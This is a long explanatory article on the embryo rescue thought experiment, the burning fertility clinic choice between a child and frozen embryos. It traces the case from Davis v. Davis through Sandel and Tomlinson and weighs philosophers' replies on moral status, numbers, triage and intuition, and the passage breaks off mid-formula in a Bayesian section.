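# The embryo rescue case: one child or a thousand embryos in a burning clinic

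## What is the embryo rescue case, and what is it meant to prove?

The embryo rescue case is a thought experiment in ethics. A fertility clinic is on fire, and a rescuer has time to carry out either a child or a container of frozen human embryos, but not both. The philosopher David Hershenov reports in *Do Pro-Lifers Believe What They Claim to Believe?* (2020) that most people say the rescuer should take the child. Many writers take that answer to reveal a belief that embryos matter less than born human beings. Since 1989, they have used the case in disputes over abortion, research that destroys embryos, and what should happen to the embryos that clinics keep in storage.

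### Frozen embryos and moral status

Clinics have these containers because of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, laboratory staff fertilise them in a dish, and the doctor transfers one or more of the resulting embryos to a uterus in the hope of a pregnancy. One round can produce more embryos than the doctor transfers, and clinics freeze the rest in liquid nitrogen for a later attempt. An embryo at this stage is a human organism a few days old. It may have only four or eight cells, and even at a week it is smaller than a grain of salt, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out. It has no brain and no sensations, and it will not grow into a baby unless a woman carries it.

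Such an embryo can matter a great deal to the couple who made it, but that is separate from its moral status, which is how much it counts morally for its own sake. *Potentiality switches and epistemic uncertainty*, an article on embryo research, uses the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's definition of a being with moral status as one towards which moral agents can have obligations. A child plainly has moral status, but a wedding ring has none, however much its owner would grieve to lose it.

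*How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes a range of views on the moral status of embryos. Some people give an embryo the same status as any other human being, while others see it as a collection of cells that deserves no special protection. Gradualists, in between, think an embryo starts with little or no moral status and acquires more as it develops.

The embryo rescue case targets only one view of the embryo's moral status, the equal status view, on which an embryo has the same moral status as a born human being. Much of the literature discusses this view in terms of persons. Perry Hendricks, in *Why the embryo rescue case is a bad argument against embryonic personhood*, uses "person" to mean any being with a right to life, regardless of age or species. Everyone in this dispute agrees that a five-year-old is a person, so anyone who holds the equal status view must say that an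 embryo is one too.

### Seven embryos in Tennessee

The first version of the case came out of a divorce. Mary Sue and Junior Davis turned to IVF after five tubal pregnancies and spent $35,000 on six failed attempts. In December 1988 their doctor retrieved nine eggs. One more transfer failed, and seven embryos remained in a freezer in Knoxville when Junior filed for divorce the following February. The couple settled everything except what to do with the embryos. Justice Martha Craig Daughtrey (1992) wrote in the Tennessee Supreme Court's opinion, *Davis v. Davis*, that they had signed no agreement about spare embryos and that the state had no statute on the matter. Mary Sue wanted to use the embryos to try for a pregnancy, but Junior wanted them to stay frozen until he had decided whether to become a father outside marriage.

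Her lawyers called Jérôme Lejeune, the French geneticist known for discovering the extra chromosome behind Down's syndrome, to testify. Origins Research's *What is in the Fridge?* prints his testimony. He called the embryos "tiny human beings" and the freezer a "concentration can", and said he had the same respect for a human being whatever its weight. But he also told the court that genetics could establish that an embryo was a human being, while it was for justice to decide whether it had the same rights as others. Junior Davis's lawyer ended his cross-examination by holding up an egg and saying he had expected to hear it called an early chicken. When the lawyer said that a live chicken would suffer if he crushed its head but a fertilised egg would feel nothing if he crushed it, Lejeune answered that the egg would still be a chicken.

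Judge W. Dale Young sided with Lejeune. In September 1989 he ruled that the seven embryos were "children in vitro", that being born was in their interests, and that Mary Sue Davis should have custody.

George Annas, a specialist in health law, attacked the testimony that year in *A French Homunculus in a Tennessee Court* (1989), whose title refers to the miniature man that some early naturalists imagined inside a sperm. Taking up a suggestion from Leonard Glantz, Annas asked readers to imagine a fire in the laboratory where the seven embryos were kept, with a two-month-old child in the opposite corner. Damschen and Schönecker (2006), in *Saving Seven Embryos or Saving One Child?*, quote him as writing that "I doubt you would have any hesitancy in saving the infant". He added that anyone who saves the infant acknowledges that child and embryo are not equals. If Judge Young's ruling was right,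 the fire threatened eight children, and a rescuer who saved the infant left seven of them behind. Annas did not take the argument much further.

In 1990 the Tennessee Court of Appeals reversed the ruling and gave the former couple joint control. The state's Supreme Court unanimously affirmed that result in June 1992, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Davis v. Davis (1992)*. By then Mary Sue Davis wanted to donate the embryos to a childless couple, and the court held that her former husband's interest in not becoming a father weighed more. Daughtrey put embryos in a category between persons and property, one that earns "special respect" because of their potential for human life. She found in Lejeune's testimony "a profound confusion between science and religion", and a footnote cites Annas for further criticism of it. In February 2024, by contrast, the Alabama Supreme Court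 held that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law. Within weeks the legislature shielded IVF providers and patients from such suits, but it did not change the court's reading of the word "child".

### From the infant to the thousand embryos

Reinhard Merkel, a law professor in Hamburg, brought the case to a wide German public in the weekly *Die Zeit* in 2001. In his version, the child is unconscious. This improves the case because a rescuer might save a conscious child only to spare it pain and terror, which the embryos would not feel, without holding any view about their moral status. Merkel also held that the conclusion would be the same whether there were seven embryos or seven thousand.

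Michael Sandel's *The Ethical Implications of Human Cloning* (2005) is the text of a lecture he gave in Berlin in May 2003. Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, was then a member of the US President's Council on Bioethics. He credited the example to Annas but changed the figures to a five-year-old girl and a tray of ten embryos, and asked whether it would be wrong to save the girl. The case was one of his three tests of what he called the "equal moral status" view. If that view were true, he argued, the law ought to punish a scientist who takes stem cells from an embryo as it punishes a murderer, and people ought to mourn the many embryos lost in natural pregnancies as they mourn dead infants. Sandel thought that an embryo was neither a person nor a mere thing, and compared the respect due to it with the respect due to an ancient sequoia. He defended stem-cell research.

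The question is easier to answer when the child is five years old rather than two months old, but the answer is harder to interpret. A two-month-old has no plans and few attachments, so apart from having been born, it is more like an embryo than a five-year-old is. A five-year-old has friends, fears and a birthday to look forward to, and a reader who saves her may be responding to any of these.

The best-known version is one that the American author Patrick S. Tomlinson posted on Twitter on 17 October 2017 (reproduced in the Irish Post, 2017). The rescuer hears a child screaming behind a door, and finds a five-year-old crying for help in one corner and a container labelled as holding 1,000 viable embryos in the other. Smoke is filling the room, and trying to save both would kill everyone. Tomlinson said that he had put the question to opponents of abortion for ten years without getting a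 straight answer, and that it destroyed their case. The pro-life group MCCL reported in *The embryo rescue argument doesn't show that some human beings are expendable* (2017) that the thread had more than 32,000 retweets within about two weeks, and noted that the thought experiment dated back to the 1980s. Tomlinson's version is philosophically weaker than Merkel's, because the child's screaming and tears bring back the distraction that Merkel had removed.

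If the choice is between one child and one embryo, the equal status view would seem to let the rescuer take either, so saving the child would not contradict it. The case challenges the view only when there are at least two embryos, and adding more widens the claimed gap in value between an embryo and a child. Suppose that a child has a value of 1, that each embryo has a value of *v*, and that values add up. Someone who puts the child ahead of *n* embryos then holds that *nv* < 1, or *v* < 1/*n*. In Annas's version, an embryo is worth less than a seventh of a child, in Sandel's less than a tenth, and in Tomlinson's less than a thousandth. Tomlinson said that he would choose the child over a million embryos. If that choice is right, either an embryo is worth less than a millionth of a child, or the values of embryos do not add up in this way.

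Tomlinson also conflated two claims. The first is that embryos are not morally equal to children. The second is that nobody believes they are, and that those who say they do are lying. Either claim could be true without the other, because someone could sincerely but mistakenly believe that embryos are equal to children, and embryos could be equal to children even if nobody believed it.

Tomlinson's evidence for the second claim was that his opponents would not answer him. This is weak evidence, because people refuse questions they take for traps, and a refusal reveals little about what they believe. Hershenov describes, and goes on to dispute, a kinder form of the accusation: opponents of abortion are unaware of their own deepest commitments, rather than hypocritical, and a clever example brings those commitments out. Tomlinson himself retreated the same day, writing in a follow-up that he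 was not denying that embryos were alive or had value, and that he had shown only that their value was not equal to a child's. That is the first claim, which is the one philosophers argue about.

### The argument in two premises

Sandel asked his question and left his audience to draw the inference. Damschen and Schönecker, who reject the argument, wrote it out for him. In substance it runs:

1. If embryos are persons, then a rescuer who can save either ten embryos or one child must save the ten.
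2. The rescuer need not save the ten.
3. Therefore embryos are not persons.

They call this an "ethical *modus tollens*", after the logicians' name for any inference of the form "if P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P". The form is valid, so the conclusion must be true if both premises are. A defender of the equal status view therefore has to reject at least one premise. The conclusion rules out only full personhood. It leaves open any lesser moral status, including Sandel's own middle position and the Tennessee court's "special respect".

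The first premise relies on the difference in numbers. In setting out the argument, Hendricks writes that one should surely save a hundred persons rather than one. But the premise also assumes that a rescuer has a duty to save the greater number, and that no other difference between the child and the embryos, such as pain or the chances of survival, outweighs that duty.

The second premise rests on an intuition, a judgement about the case that seems true without being inferred from an argument. Sandel offered no separate argument for the premise, so, as Damschen and Schönecker observe, the thought experiment has to serve as the argument. They do not object to that, since they think ethics cannot do without intuitions, but they doubt that this one holds in every such fire.

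People who discuss the case appeal to different intuitions. Sandel asked whether it would be wrong to save the girl. Answering no implies only that the rescuer *may* save her, which is consistent with thinking the rescuer may save the embryos instead. The second premise needs only this weaker claim, because if one may save the child, one has no duty to save the ten embryos instead. Yet many who use the case mean something stronger. Damschen and Schönecker take Sandel to be suggesting that it would be wrong to save the embryos and let the girl die. The philosopher Kate Greasley, in a passage that Hendricks quotes, relies on a widespread judgement that one *must* rescue the child.

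The claim that the rescuer must save the child supports a different argument: if embryos are persons, a rescuer may save ten of them instead of one child; but the rescuer may not, because the child must come first; therefore embryos are not persons. This argument is also valid, and its first premise is much harder to deny. It requires only that ten lives be a good enough reason to leave one behind, whereas Sandel's version requires that they be a compelling one. The second premise is harder to accept, because it means condemning a stranger who saves the embryos, and some readers who would have saved the child themselves will hesitate to do that. A believer in equal status can answer Sandel's version by granting that one may save the child and denying that there is a duty to save the ten. To answer this version, the same believer must either find a reason besides moral status why leaving the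 child would be wrong, or deny that it would be wrong.

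## Can someone who thinks embryos are equal to children still save the child?

Someone who believes embryos and children have equal status can consistently save the child by rejecting the first premise, that anyone who counted embryos as persons would have to save the ten embryos. Philosophers have disputed both the duty to save the greater number and the assumption that nothing else about the child outweighs that duty.

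### Must a rescuer save the greater number?

John Taurek denied that there is a duty to save the greater number in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would treat the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, because each stands to lose only his own life and nobody suffers five deaths. He added that it would not be wrong for the sixth man to keep the drug if he owned it, or for a stranger to give it to him.

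If Taurek was right, the first premise is false whatever moral status embryos have. The usual reply, which the philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed, starts with one stranger trapped at each end of a building. Tossing a coin to decide whom to save seems fair. If a third stranger then appears at one end and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the third person's life has made no difference to the decision, though it is worth as much as anyone's. Taurek could answer that the newcomer gets the same even chance as the others, but most people find it hard to believe that an additional life should make no difference.

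Taurek's view doesn't give people who believe in equal status what they want, which is a reason to always save the child. He would flip a coin, so the child would be left in the fire half the time. He would also flip a coin if the other end of the building held a thousand schoolchildren instead of embryos.

Henrik Friberg-Fernros, who defends equal status, argues instead that the right to life is a right not to be killed, rather than a right to be saved, so leaving embryos in a fire does not violate it. Simkulet (2016), in *A Critique of Henrik Friberg-Fernros's Defense of the Substance View*, replies that this argument is inconsistent with opposing abortion, as most people who share his view of embryos do. The argument also leaves the original puzzle unsolved, because a rescuer who can save only some people still needs a reason for choosing among them, even if none of them has a right to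 be rescued. If their lives are equal, there seems to be more reason to save ten than one.

A more modest objection is that the duty to save the larger group has exceptions. In *The Burning Fertility Clinic Argument Is Not Convincing*, Hyun (2022) imagines a choice between five people who are awake and six in temporary comas. The six would feel nothing in the fire, and they have breathed so much smoke that they will almost certainly die even if rescued. Surely the rescuer should save the five. Hyun concludes that one need not save the larger group when some difference between the groups gives a strong reason to save the smaller.

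That seems right, and it means the believer has to name the difference. The difference also has to be large. In Hyun's example it outweighs only one extra life, mostly because of the smoke in the six people's lungs. A reason for saving the child has to outweigh nine extra lives in Sandel's version and 999 in Tomlinson's.

### Pain, family and the future

Robert George and Christopher Tollefsen, who wrote *Embryo: A Defense of Human Life*, answered Tomlinson in an essay for Public Discourse. They agree that most people would save the girl and that the choice is reasonable. They point out that a five-year-old would suffer terror and pain in the fire, and that her family would grieve for her more than anyone would grieve for the embryos. MCCL illustrates the point about pain with the example of a firefighter who saves a screaming nurse before a comatose patient.

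Loyalty to one's own family matters too. George and Tollefsen think a parent may save a son or daughter even if three of the neighbours' children die as a result. In a version from The Boston Pilot, a Catholic newspaper, a father can wheel only one hospital bed out of a burning ward. He may choose his unconscious wife's bed over the one holding their three newborn daughters, and nobody would conclude that the girls were not human beings. But the rescuer in the clinic is usually a stranger to both the child and the embryos, so these examples show only that a reason unconnected with moral status can sometimes outweigh numbers.

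In *Why the embryo rescue case is a bad argument against embryonic personhood*, Hendricks recounts an example from Christopher Kaczor, a philosopher who opposes abortion. Given a choice between the president and a group of civilians, one should save the president, whose death might destabilise the country, even though the civilians are persons too. Kaczor also mentions people who depend on the person in danger. That could be a reason to rescue the clinic's security guard, who appears in some versions of the case, but a five-year-old has neither dependants nor public importance.

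S. Matthew Liao's *The Embryo Rescue Case* (2006) offers a reason for saving the child that concerns the child herself. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper disputes the suggestion that embryos are not "rightholders". Hershenov cites Liao for the idea that psychological ties to the future make death a greater harm. A five-year-old has hopes and desires and has begun to make plans, all of which her death would frustrate, while an embryo has none of these. The child and an embryo could therefore have the same right to life even though the child would lose more by dying, and a rescuer who can respect only one of the two claims may consider what each would lose. On this reasoning, saving the child does not by itself show that the embryos have no rights.

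Liao's reason for saving the child is stronger than the others when there are many embryos. The pain of one death is a weak reason to let a thousand people die. But if an embryo has no psychological connection with its future, its death might harm it so little that even a thousand such deaths would do less harm in total than the child's death.

This answer creates a problem for many opponents of abortion, including Hershenov, who hold that abortion is wrong largely because it deprives the embryo of a valuable future. If an embryo loses very little by dying because it has no ties to its future, they have to rest their case on its right to life instead. The answer also depends on the child's age, since a newborn has hardly any plans, yet people say they would save a newborn too.

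### An orphan whom nobody will miss

Kate Greasley, whose book-length debate with Kaczor appeared in 2018, thinks these replies miss the point, and she changes the case so that they no longer apply. As Hershenov describes her version, the child is a baby already unconscious from the smoke. It is an orphan with no friends, so nobody will mourn it, and nobody has a special duty to it or to any of the embryos. Greasley finds it just as obvious that one should save the baby, even if that means losing five embryos.

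Greasley infers from this that people believe a baby has a far higher moral status than an embryo. She thinks this best explains why they choose the child so readily, and why they still do when the pain, the family and the plans are removed from the case. Her opponents show only that saving the child is consistent with equal status. Her argument is better than Sandel's, because someone who believes in equal status cannot answer it just by listing considerations that might justify the rescue. It also matters whether those considerations produced the judgement.

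The philosopher Mathew Lu, in a review quoted by Leiter Reports (2018), applied her method to a choice between one baby and five fully conscious people in their nineties. He found his intuitions "almost entirely in favor of the baby", but did not conclude that people in their nineties have a lower moral status. His example shows that a strong preference for one over five can come from something other than moral status. The obvious source in his case is how many years each has left to live, but that consideration favours the embryos over the baby if the embryos would in fact be born.

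### Hershenov's frozen baby

Hershenov thinks this proviso explains the judgement. He argues that Greasley was right to remove the differences between the baby and the embryos, but that she left in the largest one. The baby will live once it is outside, while an embryo may not survive thawing, and perhaps no woman will ever volunteer to carry it. Hershenov compares the rescuer to an army surgeon who operates first on the soldier with the better chance of living, even though both soldiers have the same moral status. Such choices are based on triage considerations, which are reasons to save one being first because its rescue is more likely to succeed or burdens others less.

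Hershenov removes this difference by making the baby as badly off as the embryos. He imagines her frozen and in an induced coma, and as likely as an embryo to die in thawing. Borrowing from Judith Jarvis Thomson's violinist case, he adds that her kidneys are failing, so a volunteer would have to be connected to her for nine months. She is an orphan, and no volunteer is available. Hershenov now finds it "much less obvious" that one should save the baby.

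Something other than triage may have weakened his judgement, however. Hershenov says that a frozen organism is neither alive, since it is not metabolising, nor dead, since it could start again, and he admits that the moral status of such beings perplexes him. He suggests that this puzzle may distort people's reactions to frozen embryos, but it may equally distort their reactions to a frozen baby. A reader who hesitates over the baby may simply have become unsure what kind of being the baby is. The changes also mean that either rescue will probably fail, and a weak preference between two such rescues is a poor guide to how much the beings matter.

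In Hyun's version, the newborn is comatose and has the same kidney trouble, but she is not frozen. Nobody has formed a close relationship with her or the embryos, and she and the embryos have equal chances of a flourishing life after rescue. Hyun, who also rejects the argument against embryos, still finds it plausible that one ought to save her rather than five embryos. Two philosophers' reactions are thin evidence, but they suggest that the freezing, rather than the equal chances, may weaken the judgement in Hershenov's case.

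Hyun grants the intuition, then replies with a dilemma. He replaces the five embryos with five frozen fetuses that were taken from their mothers at ten weeks and need new mothers to carry them. He asks whether there is a stronger reason to save these fetuses than there was to save the embryos.

If there is no relevant difference between the fetuses and the embryos, Hyun thinks the intuition about the embryos is doubtful, because it seems plausible that one must save five ten-week fetuses rather than the newborn. If there is a difference, the fetuses must have some feature that the embryos lack. Consciousness is unlikely at ten weeks, so Hyun suggests a physical feature, such as a developing brain or a resemblance to a baby. The newborn has that feature too, so it would be a reason to save her ahead of the embryos even if they were persons, and the first premise would be false.

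The second half of the dilemma is a weaker defense than it seems. If a developing brain makes a being matter more for its own sake, then a newborn has a higher moral status than a five-day-old embryo. Hyun could still say that the embryo has a right to life, and so is a person, but he could no longer say that it is equal to a child.

### Women who are already pregnant

Another variation improves the embryos' prospects instead of worsening the baby's. George and Tollefsen imagine a fire in which the rescuer can save either four pregnant women or six men. Unlike the clinic's embryos, these unborn children don't need to be thawed or to have a volunteer carry them. George and Tollefsen expect many people to choose the women because that would save eight human beings rather than six.

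Hershenov uses the case to remove the triage difference, and changes the alternative to three mothers with their three children so that readers don't choose the women merely because they are women. He also makes the pregnancies visibly advanced, so that miscarriage is unlikely. He suspects that many readers will still save the four.

People may well save four women near term over six other people, but a fetus near term is very different from an embryo of a few days. It has a brain and looks like a baby, and a gradualist can give it a great deal of moral weight. The choice also doesn't require counting a fetus as equal to a born person. If a born person counts as 1 and a fetus as *f*, the four women and their fetuses outweigh six born people when 4 + 4*f* > 6, that is, when *f* is more than a half. A fairer test would use four women who had conceived five days earlier, and it is much less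 clear that people would count them as eight.

### How many births does the container hold?

Hershenov's triage answer also depends on how poor the embryos' prospects are. Suppose that 95% of embryos survive thawing and that 35% of the survivors lead to a live birth after transfer to a uterus. These figures are illustrative, and real rates vary with the patient and the clinic. Blackshaw and Colgrove's *Frozen Embryos and The Obligation to Adopt* reports that the philosopher Rob Lovering, a critic of the equal status view, has used a figure close to the second, a 36% chance of a birth through IVF. On the illustrative figures, each embryo thawed for transfer has a 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3325 chance of leading to a live birth, or about one in three.

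| Embryos in the container | Expected births if clinics use all of them | Share they must use to expect more than one birth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (Annas) | 2.3 | 43% |
| 10 (Sandel) | 3.3 | 30% |
| 1,000 (Tomlinson) | 333 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 (Tomlinson's "million") | 332,500 | 0.0003% |

In every row the break-even point is just over three embryos. A cautious rescuer might want more than that, because saving three embryos would still leave about a 30% chance of no birth, whereas the child is sure to live if rescued.

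How many embryos would reach a uterus depends on whose they are. Lovering reports that only 6% of couples donate their spare embryos. If the container held only spares and clinics transferred 6% of them, ten embryos would yield 0.2 expected births and a thousand would yield about 20. Triage would then give a strong reason to save the child over Sandel's tray of ten, but no reason to save her over Tomlinson's container of a thousand.

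The figures also raise the limit of 1/*n* that choosing the child over *n* embryos seemed to put on an embryo's value relative to a child's. If each rescued embryo has only a chance *p* of being born, and saving it matters only if it is born, the limit becomes 1/(*np*). If 6% of the embryos are used, choosing the child over a thousand embryos implies that an embryo is worth less than a twentieth of a child, rather than less than a thousandth. Choosing her over ten doesn't imply that an embryo is worth less than a child, because someone who valued them equally could make the same choice.

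Rescuing the embryos might barely change the total number of births, which would strengthen the case for saving the child. The anti-abortion group Live Action reports 8,457 American births from donated embryos between 2004 and 2019, or roughly 530 a year, while Lovering puts the number of surplus embryos in the millions. If too few women are willing to carry them, an embryo rescued from the fire may only be implanted in place of another frozen embryo.

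That does not apply to embryos whose own parents are waiting for them, and a working clinic stores many of those. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, police officers took boats into a flooded New Orleans hospital and brought out canisters holding 1,400 embryos. One embryo became Noah Markham, born sixteen months later. George and Tollefsen tell his story to show that rescuing embryos can be sensible. It also shows that some of the embryos in a large container are likely to be born.

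So triage can't justify saving the child over a million embryos unless almost none of them would ever be used. Someone who would still save the child needs another reason. Liao's might work, because it makes each embryo's loss very small. Otherwise, someone who thinks embryos are equal to children must either admit that an embryo counts for less than a child or save the embryos.

### The concession at large numbers

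George and Tollefsen accept that with enough embryos, though nobody can state the exact number, the rescuer would be obliged to leave the girl and take the container, just as one would at some point have to save a crowd of strangers rather than one's own daughter. But the rescuer would need to be very confident that women would carry "all or most" of the embryos to birth, and they think this almost never happens in real life.

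To defend the condition, they describe a choice between your own five-year-old and 1,000 comatose strangers. The strangers will wake only if somebody feeds and shelters them for nine months, and you are quite confident that nobody will. They argue that saving your child is reasonable and does not treat the strangers as less than fully human. They call the choice "a sad commentary" on a society that will not provide the care.

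The example works because nobody will help the strangers. Suppose volunteers would care for 20 of the thousand. The rescuer would then be weighing 20 lives against one, and it would be odd to ignore the 20 because the other 980 were going to die, but a requirement of "all or most" has that effect. At a one-in-three success rate, no container of embryos could meet it, even if a woman volunteered for every one. The example also makes the five-year-old *your own*, which adds a parent's loyalty that Tomlinson's rescuer does not have. If we remove that loyalty and relax the condition to what equal status requires, George and Tollefsen's concession would apply to many fires in which they now allow the rescuer to save the girl.

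Lovering argues that some people who believe embryos have equal status ought to adopt and carry a frozen embryo. He relies on Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Blackshaw and Colgrove reply that adoption is a poor use of the effort. By Lovering's own figures, it costs about $8,000 for a 36% chance of one birth. They cite a 2016 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the median cost of saving a life with malaria nets is $3,162, so the same money would save two or three people who are already born.

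That reply is consistent with equal status, since the goal is to save as many lives as possible, counting each one equally. But Blackshaw and Colgrove suggest paying to store spare embryos until better technology, perhaps including artificial wombs, gives them a better chance of birth. If that is worth doing, an embryo with no prospective mother today would still lose a chance of birth in the fire, and the triage case for leaving it behind is weaker than it seems if we consider only today's birth rates.

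## Is the intuition to save the child good evidence about embryos?

Someone who believes embryos and children have equal moral status can also question the intuition itself. Fewer people may share it than philosophers suppose, or nearly everyone may share it for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

### How many people would save the child?

Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment on this choice, so writers on both sides assume how people would answer. Crummett (2022), in *Is Abortion the Only Issue?*, says that most people pick the child and that philosophers who oppose abortion usually agree. Christian Apologetics Alliance (2012) discusses a version by the philosopher Dean Stretton, who assumes that virtually everyone would save five adult patients rather than ten embryos. The anti-abortion site Secular Pro-Life grants that many opponents of abortion think there is obviously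 no duty to save the embryos. Ryan Kulesa designed an argument against abortion to accommodate the intuition, according to a summary on PhilArchive.

In *Why the embryo rescue case is a bad argument against embryonic personhood*, Hendricks asks whether Greasley has done a study or just finds it convenient to assume that everyone agrees with her. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to him. In a later paper, *The Pregnancy Rescue Case*, he supports his own thought experiment with anecdotes about how people have answered it, and he allows that some people may find it intuitive to save the embryos.

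The concessions are some evidence of the intuition, because people rarely grant a point that hurts their side unless they find it compelling. But philosophers and campaigners are an unrepresentative sample, so their agreement is little evidence of how strong the intuition is in other people, or whether it holds when the number of embryos rises from ten to a million.

Surveys have asked about the moral status of embryos instead. In *Surplus embryo donation* (2025), Gilbar and Tamir surveyed 286 current and former IVF patients at three Israeli clinics. They found that 55% agreed that an embryo conceived in a laboratory has the same rights as a human being, and 62% said so of an embryo in the uterus. They also cite a survey at nine American clinics in which only 18% of patients ascribed full moral status to their embryos. Answers vary with politics too. In AP-NORC's national poll *Most support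 protecting access to IVF* (2024), Republicans were about twice as likely as other Americans to identify strongly with the statement that a fertilised egg is a person with the same rights as a pregnant woman. Unless everyone who affirmed equal rights was insincere, Tomlinson was wrong that nobody believes embryos and people are morally equal.

The Israeli answers are hard to reconcile, however. While 55% gave a laboratory embryo the same rights as a human being, 68% agreed that a fetus acquires its rights progressively during pregnancy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 23% agreed with both statements. And 65% did not prefer donating their spare embryos to discarding them, so at least 20% gave embryos equal rights but did not prefer the option that might let them be born. Many patients had other worries about donation, such as their children unknowingly meeting genetic siblings.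 It would be risky to infer from these answers whom the patients would carry out of a fire, or to infer their views on moral status from a rescue. A useful experiment would ask the same people about both the rescue and moral status, and vary the number of embryos and the age of the child.

### Fires in which the embryos might come first

The intuition also depends on the details of the case. Damschen and Schönecker describe three fires in which it is no longer obvious that the rescuer should leave the embryos behind. In the first, a young man believes he is the last survivor of a catastrophe. He can save either a boy or 100 embryos, male and female, and he has artificial wombs to grow them in. If he saves the boy, humanity will die out.

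In the second fire, the rescuer is the father of two healthy embryos that doctors will transfer to his wife the next day. The couple have already chosen names, and medical advances give the embryos as good a chance as any conceived naturally. The third fire threatens ten embryos and an unconscious woman who has only a day or so to live.

Damschen and Schönecker expect most people to save the embryos in all three cases. Yet nobody would conclude that the boy or the dying woman was not a person, so they argue that saving the child in Sandel's fire is not evidence about the status of embryos either.

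They are right that born people don't always come first. But each of their fires includes a special reason to save the embryos that would apply whatever moral status embryos had. The last man would have the same reason to save frozen eggs and sperm if he had the equipment to combine them, and nobody thinks an egg is a person. The father is protecting the children he hopes to have, and the woman would gain only a day. Sandel's argument needs only one fire in which the child may come first and only a difference in moral status could explain why. Greasley tried to construct such a case with her unconscious orphan.

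The real rescue after Hurricane Katrina is even weaker evidence, because the officers who rescued the 1,400 embryos did not leave a child behind to do it. The rescue showed that embryos can be worth a boat trip and some risk, which Sandel and the Tennessee court could accept. George and Tollefsen write in Public Discourse that Katrina's death toll would have been 1,400 higher without the rescue, but that count assumes the equal status view.

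They add a better argument. Suppose someone saves the ten embryos, all are born, and at 21 they hold a party to thank their rescuer. They argue that the rescuer could accept these thanks in good faith, while someone who had saved a crate of sperm and eggs could not claim to have rescued any children. The difference supports the view that each guest was once one of those embryos. It doesn't settle how much the embryo mattered at the time, since the guests are grateful for the lives they went on to have, and a gradualist can be glad of those lives too.

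### Aliens that look like turnips

Even if almost everyone shares the intuition, it could be a bias. Francis Beckwith, a philosopher who opposes abortion, argued in his 2007 book *Defending Life* that people favour the child because embryos do not look like us.

Stretton replied in *Critical notice* (2008), a review of the book. According to Hendricks, Stretton imagined aliens who think like adult humans but look like turnips. He thought we would still save one of them over a dish of embryos. If so, human appearance cannot be producing the intuition. Beckwith later responded to the review in *The Human Being, a Person of Substance* by defending his general case for fetal personhood.

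Stretton's example shows that people can choose to save a being over embryos even if it doesn't look human. Appearance could still influence the choice, because his aliens have minds like ours, which compensate for their looks. People may recognise a fellow creature by either its face or its conversation, and an embryo has neither. A turnip-like alien in a permanent coma would test Beckwith's claim better, though few readers will have a firm intuition about whether to save it.

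### Hendricks on how people detect agents

Hendricks's own explanation, in his 2019 paper, concerns what embryos do rather than how they look. It runs:

1. All the persons we know of are agents, beings that act by themselves in pursuit of goals. If people find it hard to see something as an agent, they will find it hard to see it as a person.
2. People detect agents automatically, mainly from movement that looks self-propelled and purposeful.
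3. Embryos show no such movement to the human eye, and nobody needs to mention an embryo's goals to explain an event.
4. Embryos will therefore seem not to be persons, and they would seem that way even if they were persons.
5. So the fact that they seem not to be persons is no evidence that they are not.

For the second step, Hendricks relies on the psychologist Justin Barrett, who proposed that humans have a "hypersensitive agency detection device". Someone who hears a bush rustle at night immediately suspects an agent, then drops the idea on noticing the wind. In experiments, people have attributed agency even to simple shapes that moved as if they had goals. Hendricks adds that automatic beliefs like these become our considered beliefs unless we see a reason to reject them, and that they make beliefs that fit them seem plausible.

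Hendricks argues that the result is an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on the basis of a belief that doesn't show the belief is false. He gives the example of a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red and believes that they are red. The owner then points out that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but they would look red whatever their colour, so the visitor should suspend judgement. Hendricks thinks we should likewise stop treating the intuition as a reason to deny that embryos are persons.

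Hendricks grants that people have a strong conviction about moral status, but explains it in a way that does not depend on its being true. This answers Greasley more directly than a list of reasons for saving the child does.

Psychologists dispute whether people have a single device of this kind and how sensitive it is, but Hendricks needs only the weaker claim that people recognise agents partly by how they move. The first step is less secure, since he calls it a testable hypothesis and supports it only by its plausibility.

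Comatose patients are a problem for that step. They don't move purposefully, yet George and Tollefsen note that many people who reject their view of embryos still think the comatose deserve full moral respect. Hendricks could reply that we know these patients belong to a kind of being that acts, and that most of them acted before they fell ill. That is plausible, but it means people can recognise patients as persons even while they show no agency. People may be relying on the patient's human body, which is Beckwith's explanation, or on the patient's past. Greasley's unconscious baby is a harder example, since it isn't moving either and has very little past.

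George and Tollefsen also suggest that many of the same people would save a five-year-old girl rather than three comatose patients. If so, rescuers can pass over a motionless person who has full moral status, which gives Hendricks some support. But the girl would suffer in the fire and the patients might never wake, so people might choose her for reasons other than her agency.

In a later thought experiment by Hendricks, a nurse can stop only one of two mistaken operations. One would abort the 99-day-old fetus of a woman in a permanent coma. The other would delay a different woman's abortion past a legal deadline, so that she would have to stay pregnant. Hendricks reports that the vast majority of people he has asked would save the fetus, and he points out that it shows no signs of agency. People therefore seem willing to give a being considerable moral weight even when it has no visible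 agency. The lack of agency might still stop them from seeing the fetus as a person, since they could choose to save it without believing that it is one. A fetus of that age also looks far more human than a frozen embryo. Other philosophers have published replies to this later paper, but the 2019 argument seems to have drawn none.

The comparison with the factory has a deeper weakness. Red light misleads the visitor by making a white widget look red, but people who see no agency in an embryo are not making a mistake, because an embryo of a few days has no goals, plans or experiences. Hendricks needs this lack of agency to have no bearing on moral status. He says there is no good reason to think that only beings our minds easily recognise have a right to life. Someone who thinks full moral status requires some kind of mind will disagree, and will say that the intuition responds to the right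 feature. Hendricks's argument therefore works only if that view is wrong, and the case was supposed to help decide whether it is.

### How far should the intuition move a belief?

Hendricks also puts his conclusion in terms of probability. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let *H* be the hypothesis that embryos are persons and *E* the fact that people have the intuition that they are not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone should assign to *H* after learning *E*:

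P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ [P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not-*H*) × P(not-*H*)]

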